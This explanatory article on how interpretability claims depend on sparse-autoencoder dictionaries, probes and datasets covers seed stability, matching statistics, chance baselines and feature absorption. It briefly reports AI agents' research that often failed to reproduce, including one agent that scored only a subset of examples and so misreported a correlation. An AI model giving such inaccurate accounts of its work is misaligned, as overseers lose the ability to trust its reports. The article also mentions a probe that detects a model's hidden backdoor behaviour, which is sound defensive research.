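# How interpretability claims depend on the dictionary, the probes and the dataset, and how to test and report that dependence

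## What does it mean for an interpretability claim to depend on a dictionary, a probe set and a dataset?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a neural network, whereas behavioural testing looks only at inputs and outputs. Its results often take the form "the model has a feature for X" or "the model uses this direction to do Y". To get such a result, a researcher picks a layer and chooses which text to run through the model. The researcher then either trains a second, smaller network to split the layer's numbers into parts or fits a classifier to look for a named concept in them. The claim depends on these choices in the sense that different ones might have led to a different result.

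Suppose a paper about a language model reports that "latent 4,217 at layer 12 represents legal language and drives legal wording". Many choices went into this claim, but a reader without some background could take it for a plain fact about the model.

### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers most often study the residual stream, a running total to which each component of the network adds its output. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream has only 512 numbers per token. Pythia-70M is one of the models studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

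A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so studying units one at a time works badly. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers in an activation. They measure how strongly a concept is present by how far an activation extends along the corresponding direction. The assumption that this works is called the linear representation hypothesis.

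A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles, and a language model presumably represents far more than 512 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network uses directions that are almost at right angles, which interfere little as long as few of the concepts occur at once. If so, there are more directions worth finding than the activation has dimensions. A dictionary is an attempt to list these directions. It is a learned set of directions, and adding up a few of them gives an approximation of any given activation.

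Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains unproven in large language models. Units can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough units for each concept to have its own, and dictionary learning can return interpretable directions where there is no superposition. An interpretable dictionary is therefore weak evidence for superposition, the theory that led people to train dictionaries.

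### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer. From an activation h it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line turns the activation into a longer list of values z, one for each latent. The function σ sets many of them to zero; in the simplest version it removes the negative ones. The second line multiplies each latent's value by that latent's own direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds everything up into ĥ, a rebuilt copy of h. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce

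loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on z)

so that the copy is accurate while few latents are active, with λ setting how much accuracy the builder will give up for sparsity. The natural penalty would be a count of active latents, but a count gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so the standard SAE penalises the sum of their absolute values instead. A common variant, the Top-k SAE, keeps only the k largest latents for each token and needs no such penalty.

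This loss has no term for law, meaning, or what the model will do next. The number 4,217 is a column's position in W_dec. A person or another language model added the label "legal language" afterwards, based on the text on which the latent was active.

It helps to distinguish a "latent", a unit of a particular dictionary, from a "feature", the property of the input that the latent supposedly represents. Most of the literature doesn't make this distinction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) calls the dictionary's hidden units features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" for any subspace of the representation, interpretable or not. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, so under their definition the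 claim "the model has a legal feature" requires an intervention experiment.

### What the builder decides

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model, and explained their choices unusually clearly. They used activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because this required less compute and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, using the same sparsity coefficient. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of latents that never activated over a sample of ten million tokens rose from about 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest.

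Scaling Monosemanticity also names each latent together with its dictionary. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, is 34M/31164353, where 34M identifies the dictionary. "Latent 4,217" is ambiguous without such a prefix, because a second dictionary for the same layer will also have a latent 4,217, and there is no reason to expect that one to have anything to do with law.

A dictionary's width affects which concepts get their own latent. As dictionaries grow, one latent often splits into several, so a latent active on every sense of "bank" may be replaced by separate latents for investment banks and river banks. A narrow dictionary for layer 12 might have a single latent for legal prose, while a wide one might have separate latents for contracts, statutes and court citations but none for legal prose in general. The builder also picks the architecture, the training text and the seed, which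 is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. Barez and colleagues say that often fewer than half of the latents reappear when the seed changes.

### Probes start from the label

A probe works in the opposite order. The researcher picks the concept first, collects labelled examples of it, and fits a simple classifier to their activations. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(W h + b)

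where ŷ is the predicted label, the examples determine W and b, and g converts the raw score into a prediction, such as a probability. For a yes-or-no concept W has a single row, so the probe amounts to one direction in the same space as the dictionary's columns. With z in place of h, the same formula gives a probe on latents.

A probe for legal language learns whatever best separates the passages labelled "legal" from those labelled "other". If the legal passages are contracts and the others are recipes, the probe may rely mostly on sentence length or the word "shall". The probe set, meaning the concepts tested, the probes and their labelled examples, can also affect a claim that seems to concern only a dictionary. Latent 4,217 in the invented paper may have been chosen because it was the closest match to a legal-text probe among thousands of latents. In that case, the choice of latent depended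 partly on the contracts and recipes used to train the probe.

### Where data enters

Text comes into such a study at up to four points, and "the dataset" can mean any of them.

The dictionary-training text supplies the activations that the SAE learns to reconstruct. For one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues used the first 10,000 documents of the Pile, a large public text collection, which gave about seven million activations. The probe examples are the labelled passages just described. The evaluation corpus is the text on which someone examines the finished dictionary or probe. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe a latent from text on which it was active, then predict its activity on other samples. Intervention prompts are the inputs on which someone changes the model's activations and watches its output. Cunningham and colleagues used sentences about two people in a shop, which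 the model had to complete with the right name. They had not trained the dictionaries specifically for that task.

The training text and the evaluation text may be the same or very different. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their latents with the passages from the SAE's own training dataset that activate them most strongly, so their evaluation text was not independent of the training text. But the Golden Gate Bridge latent also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained on short questions and answers about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe detected inputs that triggered a hidden behaviour with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

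For latent 4,217, the four datasets might be web pages, contracts compared with recipes, American court opinions, and the openings of business letters. A reader who learns only that the paper "used a legal dataset" cannot tell whether the latent is active on law or on formal English in general. To tell, they would need to know whether the evaluation corpus contained any formal English that was not legal.

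### Two meanings of "ablation"

*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) traces the term "ablation" to Newell, who introduced it for removing a component of a technical system and observing the change in performance. In deep learning, it now covers a range of loosely related studies, many of which serve to justify a new module after the fact. *AblationBench* (2025) notes that these studies can change parts of a method as well as remove them. Interpretability researchers use the word for disabling part of a network to learn what it does, much as neuroscientists speak of lesions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists several ways to do this, including replacing activations with zero or with an average.

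Latent ablation removes or replaces one latent's contribution while the model runs. An ablation study leaves the model unchanged and varies one methodological choice in the analysis to check whether the conclusion still holds.

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues includes both a latent ablation and an ablation study. For the latent ablation, they subtracted a latent that was active on apostrophes. The prediction that fell most was the letter "s", as one would expect if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's". For the ablation study, they retrained a dictionary without the sparsity penalty. It no longer did better than principal component analysis, an older way of splitting up activations, at steering the model towards a different name with few edits, which tied the advantage to sparsity. Removing latent 4,217 and counting legal terms would be a latent ablation. It would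 not show whether a dictionary trained with another seed contains a latent with the same effect.

### Five kinds of claim

"Represents legal language and drives legal wording" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

| Kind of claim | Version for the example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Information is readable | Layer-12 activations allow a probe to tell legal text from other text | Probe accuracy on new labelled examples |
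| A latent matches a description | Latent 4,217 is active on legal language | How well the description predicts activity on fresh text |
| A latent has a causal effect | Changing latent 4,217 changes how much legal wording the model produces | Outputs with and without the change |
| A latent is the model's own unit, or the only mechanism | The model itself handles legal language through this latent, or through nothing else | Results that exclude rival units and rival routes |
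| One dictionary is better than another | This dictionary isolates legal language better than its rival | The same measure on both, over several training runs |

Joshi and colleagues rank evidence on a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is associations, the next is the effects of interventions, and the highest is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on this very input under an intervention that nobody carried out. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. In their example, a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a harmful request. This result supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. The activations may contain information that no later layer uses.

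A matching description is also an association, and a weaker one than it looks. One of the latents that Cunningham and colleagues list is a real counterpart of the invented example. GPT-4 described it as "legal terms and court case references", but the activity predicted from that description correlated with the latent's true activity at only 0.19. A neighbouring latent for the letter W reached 0.55, though both labels sound convincing. Also, "when the latent is active, the text is legal" does not imply "when the text is legal, the latent is active". Templeton and colleagues set out to establish the first, which they call specificity, and test the latent's influence on behaviour separately. The converse can fail, as it did for the apostrophe latent, which was active only on apostrophes but not on all of them. Other latents covered "I'll" and "don't".

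An intervention supports a stronger claim, but only for the inputs and the edit that someone tested. If changing a direction changes refusal, that direction matters under those conditions, though other structures may matter too. Barez and colleagues point out that steering with a well-known refusal direction does not show that the direction captures all of how the model represents refusal. Claims that a latent is the model's own unit are the hardest to support, because a good SAE score shows that one sparse description fits, and many others might fit equally well.

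A comparison between dictionaries is a claim about tools, so it can be true even if neither dictionary contains the model's own units. It still requires a measure of quality. Templeton and colleagues write that they lack a gold standard for the quality of a dictionary and use the training loss as a proxy. According to Barez and colleagues, better scores on such proxies do not reliably lead to better results in use.

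The invented sentence does not keep these separate. "Drives" is a causal claim. "Represents" could mean that the information is readable, that the description fits, or that the model has a unit for law, and readers will tend to assume the strongest of the three.

### Writing the conditions into the result

One remedy is to treat every finding as the value of a function,

R(model, layer, dictionary, probe set, data, intervention)

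where R is the quantity that somebody measured: an accuracy, a correlation, a change in the output. With invented numbers, the causal half of the example becomes: in this model, at layer 12, with a Top-k dictionary of 16,384 latents trained on web text with seed 0, setting latent 4,217 to zero on 200 openings of business letters lowers the share of legal terms in the continuations from 9% to 4%. No probe was involved, so that slot stays empty. A result about readable information may have no dictionary and no intervention.

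Some slots hold more than one choice. "Data", for example, covers the four kinds of text above. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines even a single model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, any of which could have been different.

The original sentence is a much broader claim than the measurement supports. Without conditions, "Latent 4,217 drives legal wording" implies that R would stay roughly the same for other prompts and other ways of switching the latent off. "The model has a unit for legal language" implies that R would also stay roughly the same for other dictionaries. Either claim may be true, but testing it requires varying these conditions and measuring R again.

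### Rerunning, refitting and testing elsewhere

Varying the slots of R is a form of repetition, and the terms for repetition are used inconsistently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) reports that the Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" that year. "Reproduced" now means that another team got the result with the original code and data, and "replicated" means that it did so with its own. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers and found eight different concerns grouped under reproducibility. For interpretability, stating which slots of R stayed fixed is clearer than using either term.

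Rerunning a study's code keeps the dictionary, probe set and dataset fixed, but it catches broken software and misreported numbers. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that reran 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. The standard was strict, since an item had to pass in all three automated runs, and many failures were missing packages or mismatched array shapes. Some failures affected the results. In one project, a reported correlation of 0.66 came out as 0.72 because the original agent had scored only a subset of the examples. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out that rerunning the same code on the same data can also repeat a wrong result.

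Refitting means training the dictionary again with a new seed, or fitting the probe again on a new sample of examples. The official definitions don't address this case. A team that downloads the original dictionary and a team that runs the original training script with a new seed both use the original materials, but only the second team learns whether anything like latent 4,217 reappears. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the same SAE, trained twice on the same data and model, might yield different concepts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) adds that a latent can look interpretable without recurring across training runs.

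Testing on new data or a new model shows how widely the finding holds. The test is easy to define for new data, because researchers can keep the dictionary and examine latent 4,217 on Spanish contracts. For a new model, it is not obvious what would count as the same finding, because the model needs its own dictionary, with its own numbering. Trott suggests several ways in which two mechanisms can correspond, such as performing the same function, sitting at a similar depth, or appearing at a similar point in training. He tested the idea on attention heads, which move information between tokens, focusing on those that attend to the immediately preceding token. Across nine seeds of each of four small Pythia models, these heads emerged at about the same point, after roughly two billion tokens of training. Their position in the network varied considerably more. A claim about when they form would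 therefore have carried over from one model to the next, though a claim about their position might not have.

A replication can likewise reproduce an effect but not its explanation. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat, on open models, a published finding about how a language model plans words ahead in a poem. The original gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the replicators had to work out part of the intervention. They recovered the shape of the published curve and located where in the network the intervention acted, but none of their probes found the planned-word features that the original had described at the line break. In the legal example, the equivalent would be a second model in which some edit at a middle layer reduces legal wording by a similar amount, but no latent in that model's dictionary is active on legal text.

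## If the same dictionary is trained twice, how many features come back?

Retraining a dictionary with a new seed changes only its random starting weights, while the model, layer, text and settings stay the same. If a latent has no counterpart after such a small change, it is hard to argue that the model itself has that unit. Published estimates of the share of latents that come back range from 30% to more than 90%, partly because the dictionaries differ and partly because researchers count matches in different ways.

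Studies also differ in what the seed controls. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) gave each run different starting weights but the same data in the same order. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which reported that training was robust across two seeds, the seed also determined the text samples. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Agreement between two of those dictionaries may therefore come partly from their shared starting weights.

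### Matching latents between runs

A latent's index in one dictionary doesn't carry over to another, so researchers pair latents by their decoder directions, the columns of W_dec. They usually compare these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

The simplest matching rule pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second, so several latents can share a partner. One-to-one assignment gives every latent a different partner and maximizes total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. When a latent splits in two, nearest matching can link both new latents to the old one, while one-to-one assignment has to give one of them a worse partner.

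In practice, the choice between the two rules matters little. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of recurring latents with either rule. Gerasimov and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the sets of latents matched by the two rules overlapped by 98%.

The choice of statistic to calculate from the matches matters more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and a stricter share. The stricter share counts a latent only if the encoder and decoder matchings agree on its partner and both cosines exceed 0.7. The paper excludes latents that collapsed during training, which would otherwise count as failures to match.

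A threshold of 0.7 is fairly generous. Two directions can be about 46 degrees apart and still match, though at that angle only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of recurring latents fell for every type of SAE they tried, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. A claim that "60% of latents recur" therefore needs to include the threshold used.

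Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a score without one, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries A and B with F latents each, it is

PW-MCC(A, B) = max over π of (1/F) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

where π is a one-to-one pairing, so the score is the average cosine under the best pairing. The absolute value treats opposite directions as the same. With more than two runs, researchers average the score over all pairs of runs. A score of 0.8 could mean that 80% of the latents are identical and the rest unrelated, or that every latent has moved by 37 degrees.

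For a claim about one latent, the more useful quantity is its reappearance probability. Gerasimov and colleagues compare one dictionary with N others and estimate it for latent i as

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

where Xᵢ is the number of other dictionaries that contain a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7 to latent i. The average of p̂ over all latents is the average share that find a match in another run. But a reliable p̂ for a single latent takes many runs. A latent that returns three times out of four will still turn up in all of four further runs about 32% of the time. With 95 further runs, the standard error is at most about 0.05.

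### What random directions would score

Two unrelated dictionaries don't have a PW-MCC of zero, because each latent gets to pick its partner from thousands of candidates.

The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For large d it is nearly normal, so the chance that it exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly as exp(−t²/2). Among F random directions, about one will be that close when F · exp(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln F). The best match is therefore about

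√(2 ln F / d)

For 16,384 latents, the approximation gives about 0.09 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, about 0.16 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 or Pythia-160M, and about 0.39 in 128 dimensions. It slightly overestimates the true value at these sizes.

Average cosines need to be compared with this level. The share of features with a cosine above a threshold is less affected by chance matches. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from zero, so random directions practically never reach it.

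In an early forum post, *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, the best-match cosines formed two clusters, near 0.3 and near 1. For the post's 128-dimensional activations and dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 latents, the formula gives 0.29 to 0.38, so the lower cluster is about where unrelated directions would fall.

Toy experiments are especially prone to this problem. Song and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data made from 16 known directions in eight dimensions. Top-k SAEs recovered the known directions with an average cosine of 0.97, and standard SAEs with 0.63. But in eight dimensions, the nearest of 16 random directions to a known direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.68 with it, and one-to-one matching lowers this only slightly, so the standard SAEs' 0.63 is probably close to what an untrained dictionary would score.

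Real activations can raise the chance level further. The formula assumes that directions spread evenly over all d dimensions, but activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an SAE learns to reconstruct the parts that vary. If the latents of a GPT-2 dictionary used only 50 of the 768 dimensions, the best match by chance would rise from 0.16 to about 0.62. Trained dictionaries seem much less extreme. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that pairs of trained decoder directions were only slightly more alike than pairs of random ones. Still, beating a random dictionary is a weak test. Gerasimov and colleagues used a stricter baseline by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. A much smaller share of latents recurred in nearly every run than with the trained model, although automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score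 well.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (ICML 2026) compares each stability score with a random-dictionary baseline for that score. When computing time was limited, the SAEs' reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity of their decoder directions was still within 1.5% of chance. Someone who monitored only reconstruction error would have stopped training with a dictionary whose directions were almost entirely specific to that run.

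Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* tracked the similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds, using a small transformer for modular arithmetic with 128-dimensional activations. Reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20, but the average best cosine between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended near 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. On Pythia-410M, a larger language model, long training gave 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. These ratios can't be compared directly, because chance in the small model is about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times chance there. Liu also saw a jump to 0.888 at epoch 10, after restarting inactive latents, but it soon faded, so an early measurement would have been misleading.

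Matching directions doesn't show whether the matched latents are active on the same inputs. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve differential equations, therefore reports the correlation between matched latents' activation maps as well as the matched cosine and its random baseline. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested a standard SAE on artificial data with 3,072 known directions. The SAE's directions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true ones, but its activation values had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true values. Keeping the dictionary and recalculating the values separately for each input raised the correlation to 0.975, so most of the error in the values came from the encoder. If the direction of latent 4,217 comes back in a second run, someone still has to check that the matching latent is active on the same legal passages.

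### Why the estimates differ

Paulo and Belrose used the strict rule, which requires agreement between encoder and decoder and both cosines to be at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents met this rule across two seeds for a Top-k SAE with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% did for one with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. They then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia. On average, about 35% of the latents in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs.

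Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Standard SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed k, agreed more across seeds than Top-k SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Earlier reports of more than 90% overlap on GPT-2 came from smaller, standard SAEs.

The latents that did not reappear in the second run were often interpretable. One was active on articles and other words common in formal and legal language, such as licensing terms and court documents. Given that description, a language model could tell active from inactive examples with 91% accuracy. The latent matched to it in the second run was active on punctuation, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.27. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its contrast, so it is not typical. But a researcher with only the first dictionary would have had no sign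 that this latent depended on the seed.

Song and colleagues trained Top-k SAEs with much higher PW-MCCs, 0.82 on Pythia-160M (16,384 latents, 20 active per token) and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B (65,536 latents, 80 active per token). They tried a range of sparsity settings and selected the one with the highest PW-MCC. The results therefore show that tuning can produce a consistency of about 0.80, but not that a dictionary chosen for other reasons will have it.

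In their breakdown of matched pairs on Pythia-160M, about 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58 and about 8% were below 0.34, so most latents had a recognisable counterpart and a minority had none. The rarest group of latents, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest latents tended to have no counterpart, but the relation was not steady, and a fair number of frequently active latents had none either.

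| Study | Model | Top-k dictionary | Score | Result | Chance, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 latents | Share passing the strict rule | 30% | Near 0 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 latents | Share passing the strict rule | 42% | Near 0 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 latents | PW-MCC | 0.82 | About 0.16 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 latents | PW-MCC | 0.79 | About 0.10 |
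| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 latents | Mean p̂, decoder only | About 0.75 | Near 0 |

Studies disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues got 0.82 for Top-k and 0.47 for the standard SAE, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite order. Gerasimov and colleagues' results agree with Paulo and Belrose's. On GPT-2, 81% of a standard SAE's latents returned in nearly every run, compared with 52% for a Top-k SAE of similar sparsity. But the standard SAE had a worse reconstruction, explaining 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

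Inactive latents may explain part of the conflict. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, many of the standard SAE's latents were almost never active, and these matched poorly and pulled down the average. The training recipes and tuning also differed, so the claim that top-k SAEs are less stable is conditional on both.

### Which latents return across 96 runs

With two or three seeds, we can tell that some latents are unstable, but not reliably which ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 Top-k SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 64 latents active per token and was trained on a billion tokens of web text. Only the starting weights varied, as in the study by Paulo and Belrose.

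The mean p̂ was about 0.75, but p̂ varied widely between latents. About 52% of latents returned in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% returned in at most 5%. The researchers call these two groups stable and unstable. Training on more text reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8%.

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group's descriptions and 32% of the stable group's. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone. A researcher with a single dictionary can therefore use these differences as a rough warning sign, although Paulo and Belrose's legal latent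 shows that a latent with a meaningful description can still be unstable.

The researchers used a masking test to measure how much stable and unstable latents each contributed. They removed randomly chosen latents from the reconstruction and put the result into GPT-2 in place of the original activations. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are less active. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and only modestly worsened the model's next-token predictions. Removing the stable latents did much more damage. These results are averages over general web text, so removing a latent for court citations could barely change them even if that latent matters a great deal in court opinions.

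Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents occupied a recurring part of the activation space. They took the main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one run and used them to approximate the unstable latents of another. This worked almost as well as using the second run's own main directions. If the unstable latents were just noise, their directions should have little in common from one run to the next.

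They then built an artificial example to show how this can happen, with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, because each run divided the plane differently. The plane was still recognisable across runs. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2.

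The recurring region in GPT-2 is also large. By one measure, the unstable latents effectively used about 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions (59% to 65%), compared with about 80% for stable latents. A latent's presence in such a large region is therefore weak evidence of what it represents.

Combining several runs can produce a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear across runs. After brief further training on about two million tokens, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Its score for automatic descriptions rose from 0.82 to 0.85, but its scores on two tests that remove latents fell from 0.27 to 0.26 and from 0.11 to 0.09. The further training also made some of the selected latents less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable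 directions help somewhat with reconstruction. Choi and colleagues improved stability within a single run by replacing the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. In four vision and language settings, this raised the agreement between dictionaries by 17.6% over the average of six types of SAE.

### Claims about a latent, a group or a subspace

A claim about a single latent survives a new seed only if that latent returns, and the dictionary's average doesn't show whether it does. In the GPT-2 experiment, a latent picked at random had roughly an even chance of being stable. Testing the invented paper's claim about latent 4,217 would require training more dictionaries, reporting the latent's p̂ along with the threshold, and checking its counterparts on the same legal passages. There would be more reason to expect the latent to return if it were frequently active. In *A Testable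 Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) predict that dictionaries recover the most common features first, and that these persist as dictionaries grow. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in 4,000-latent dictionaries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. Whether such latents are the model's own units depends on whether there is a unique dictionary to find.

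A claim about a group of latents can hold even when retraining changes which latents are in the group. For example, the claim "removing the ten latents most active on legal text reduces legal wording" doesn't depend on any particular latent. A researcher can test it by applying the same selection rule to each new dictionary and comparing the effects. The result might hold in every run even if the first dictionary has one latent for both contracts and statutes and the second has a separate latent for each.

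A claim about a subspace is weaker still, but it may be the only one a researcher can make about unstable latents. The claim would be that activations within a small subspace distinguish legal text, without specifying a direction in it. The GPT-2 result makes this worth testing, but the researcher would have to find a much smaller subspace than the one that recurred there and show that it recurs with new seeds.

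Claims that a model lacks a feature are the least reliable when they rest on a single dictionary. A dictionary trained with one seed may have no latent for Supreme Court citations even though another seed produces a good one, so the missing latent is no evidence that the model doesn't represent them.

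## Is there one correct dictionary to find?

Nobody knows yet whether there is one correct dictionary. If a model builds its activations from a fixed list of directions, differences between dictionaries are errors in recovering that list, and better training should shrink them. If it doesn't, several dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well, and "the model's feature for legal language" may not correspond to any single latent. Experiments support both views. Much of the debate is about what happens to latents when a builder changes a dictionary's width (its number of latents) or its sparsity (how many latents are active at once).

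### Splitting and absorption

Wider dictionaries tend to split broad latents, such as one that covers every sense of "bank". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B dictionaries that track a token's first letter. In one dictionary of 16,000 latents, they found two for the letter L, one active on tokens that start with "l" and the other on tokens that start with "L". To detect such splits, they fitted a probe to the best latent for a letter and then to the best two. If adding the second latent makes the probe much more accurate, the concept is probably split between the two. This kind of split does little harm because both latents are easy to find.

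Absorption is harder to notice. In another of these dictionaries, latent 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that start with S, but on "short" latent 1085 was active instead. The direction of latent 1085 had a small component along the "starts with S" direction, and Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model relied on it. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the model's preference for the right first letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. After they removed the component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

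This arrangement lowers the training loss. For example, suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular features of strength 1, and "short" never occurs without "starts with S". With one latent for each feature, the word "short" activates two latents, whose values add up to 2. A latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation alone, with a value of √2 (about 1.41). The reconstruction is just as accurate, and the sparsity penalty is lower. Chanin and colleagues saw this happen in a small SAE trained on four known features when they made one feature occur only with another. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered each of them.

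Absorption turned up in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or sparsity didn't get rid of it. Latent 4,217 from the invented paper could therefore be active on most legal text but inactive on patents, because a patent latent has absorbed the patent cases. Reading the passages that activate latent 4,217 most strongly would never reveal the gap. Removing latent 4,217 would also leave in place the patent latent, which contains part of the legal direction.

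### What larger dictionaries add

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The paper uses two new methods to compare eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by inserting a latent from a larger dictionary and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the stitched version counts it twice. Latents that lowered the error tended to have a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary, so the researchers used this threshold to sort the rest. In the 1,536-latent dictionary, 657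 latents had no close counterpart in the 768-latent one. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the error was 22% higher than elsewhere for the smaller dictionary and 13% higher for the larger one.

Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but there could still be a single correct dictionary, since a small one might contain part of it. The second method challenges that idea more strongly. It uses a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions of another dictionary instead of a model's activations. Leask and colleagues used one to approximate each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary with about 4 out of 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein was split into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini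 picked that latent's own description out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, so latents in the large dictionary are partly combinations of latents from a small one.

Sparsity could explain why. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can give each of the nine combinations its own latent and use only one. Training for sparsity favours the nine combined latents, although they are less basic, so widening a dictionary can move it away from the simplest units.

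There is evidence that latents break down into parts, but it is limited. The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and approximating a direction well as a sum of parts doesn't show that the model adds up those parts. Leask and colleagues also studied only two models and didn't test very large dictionaries.

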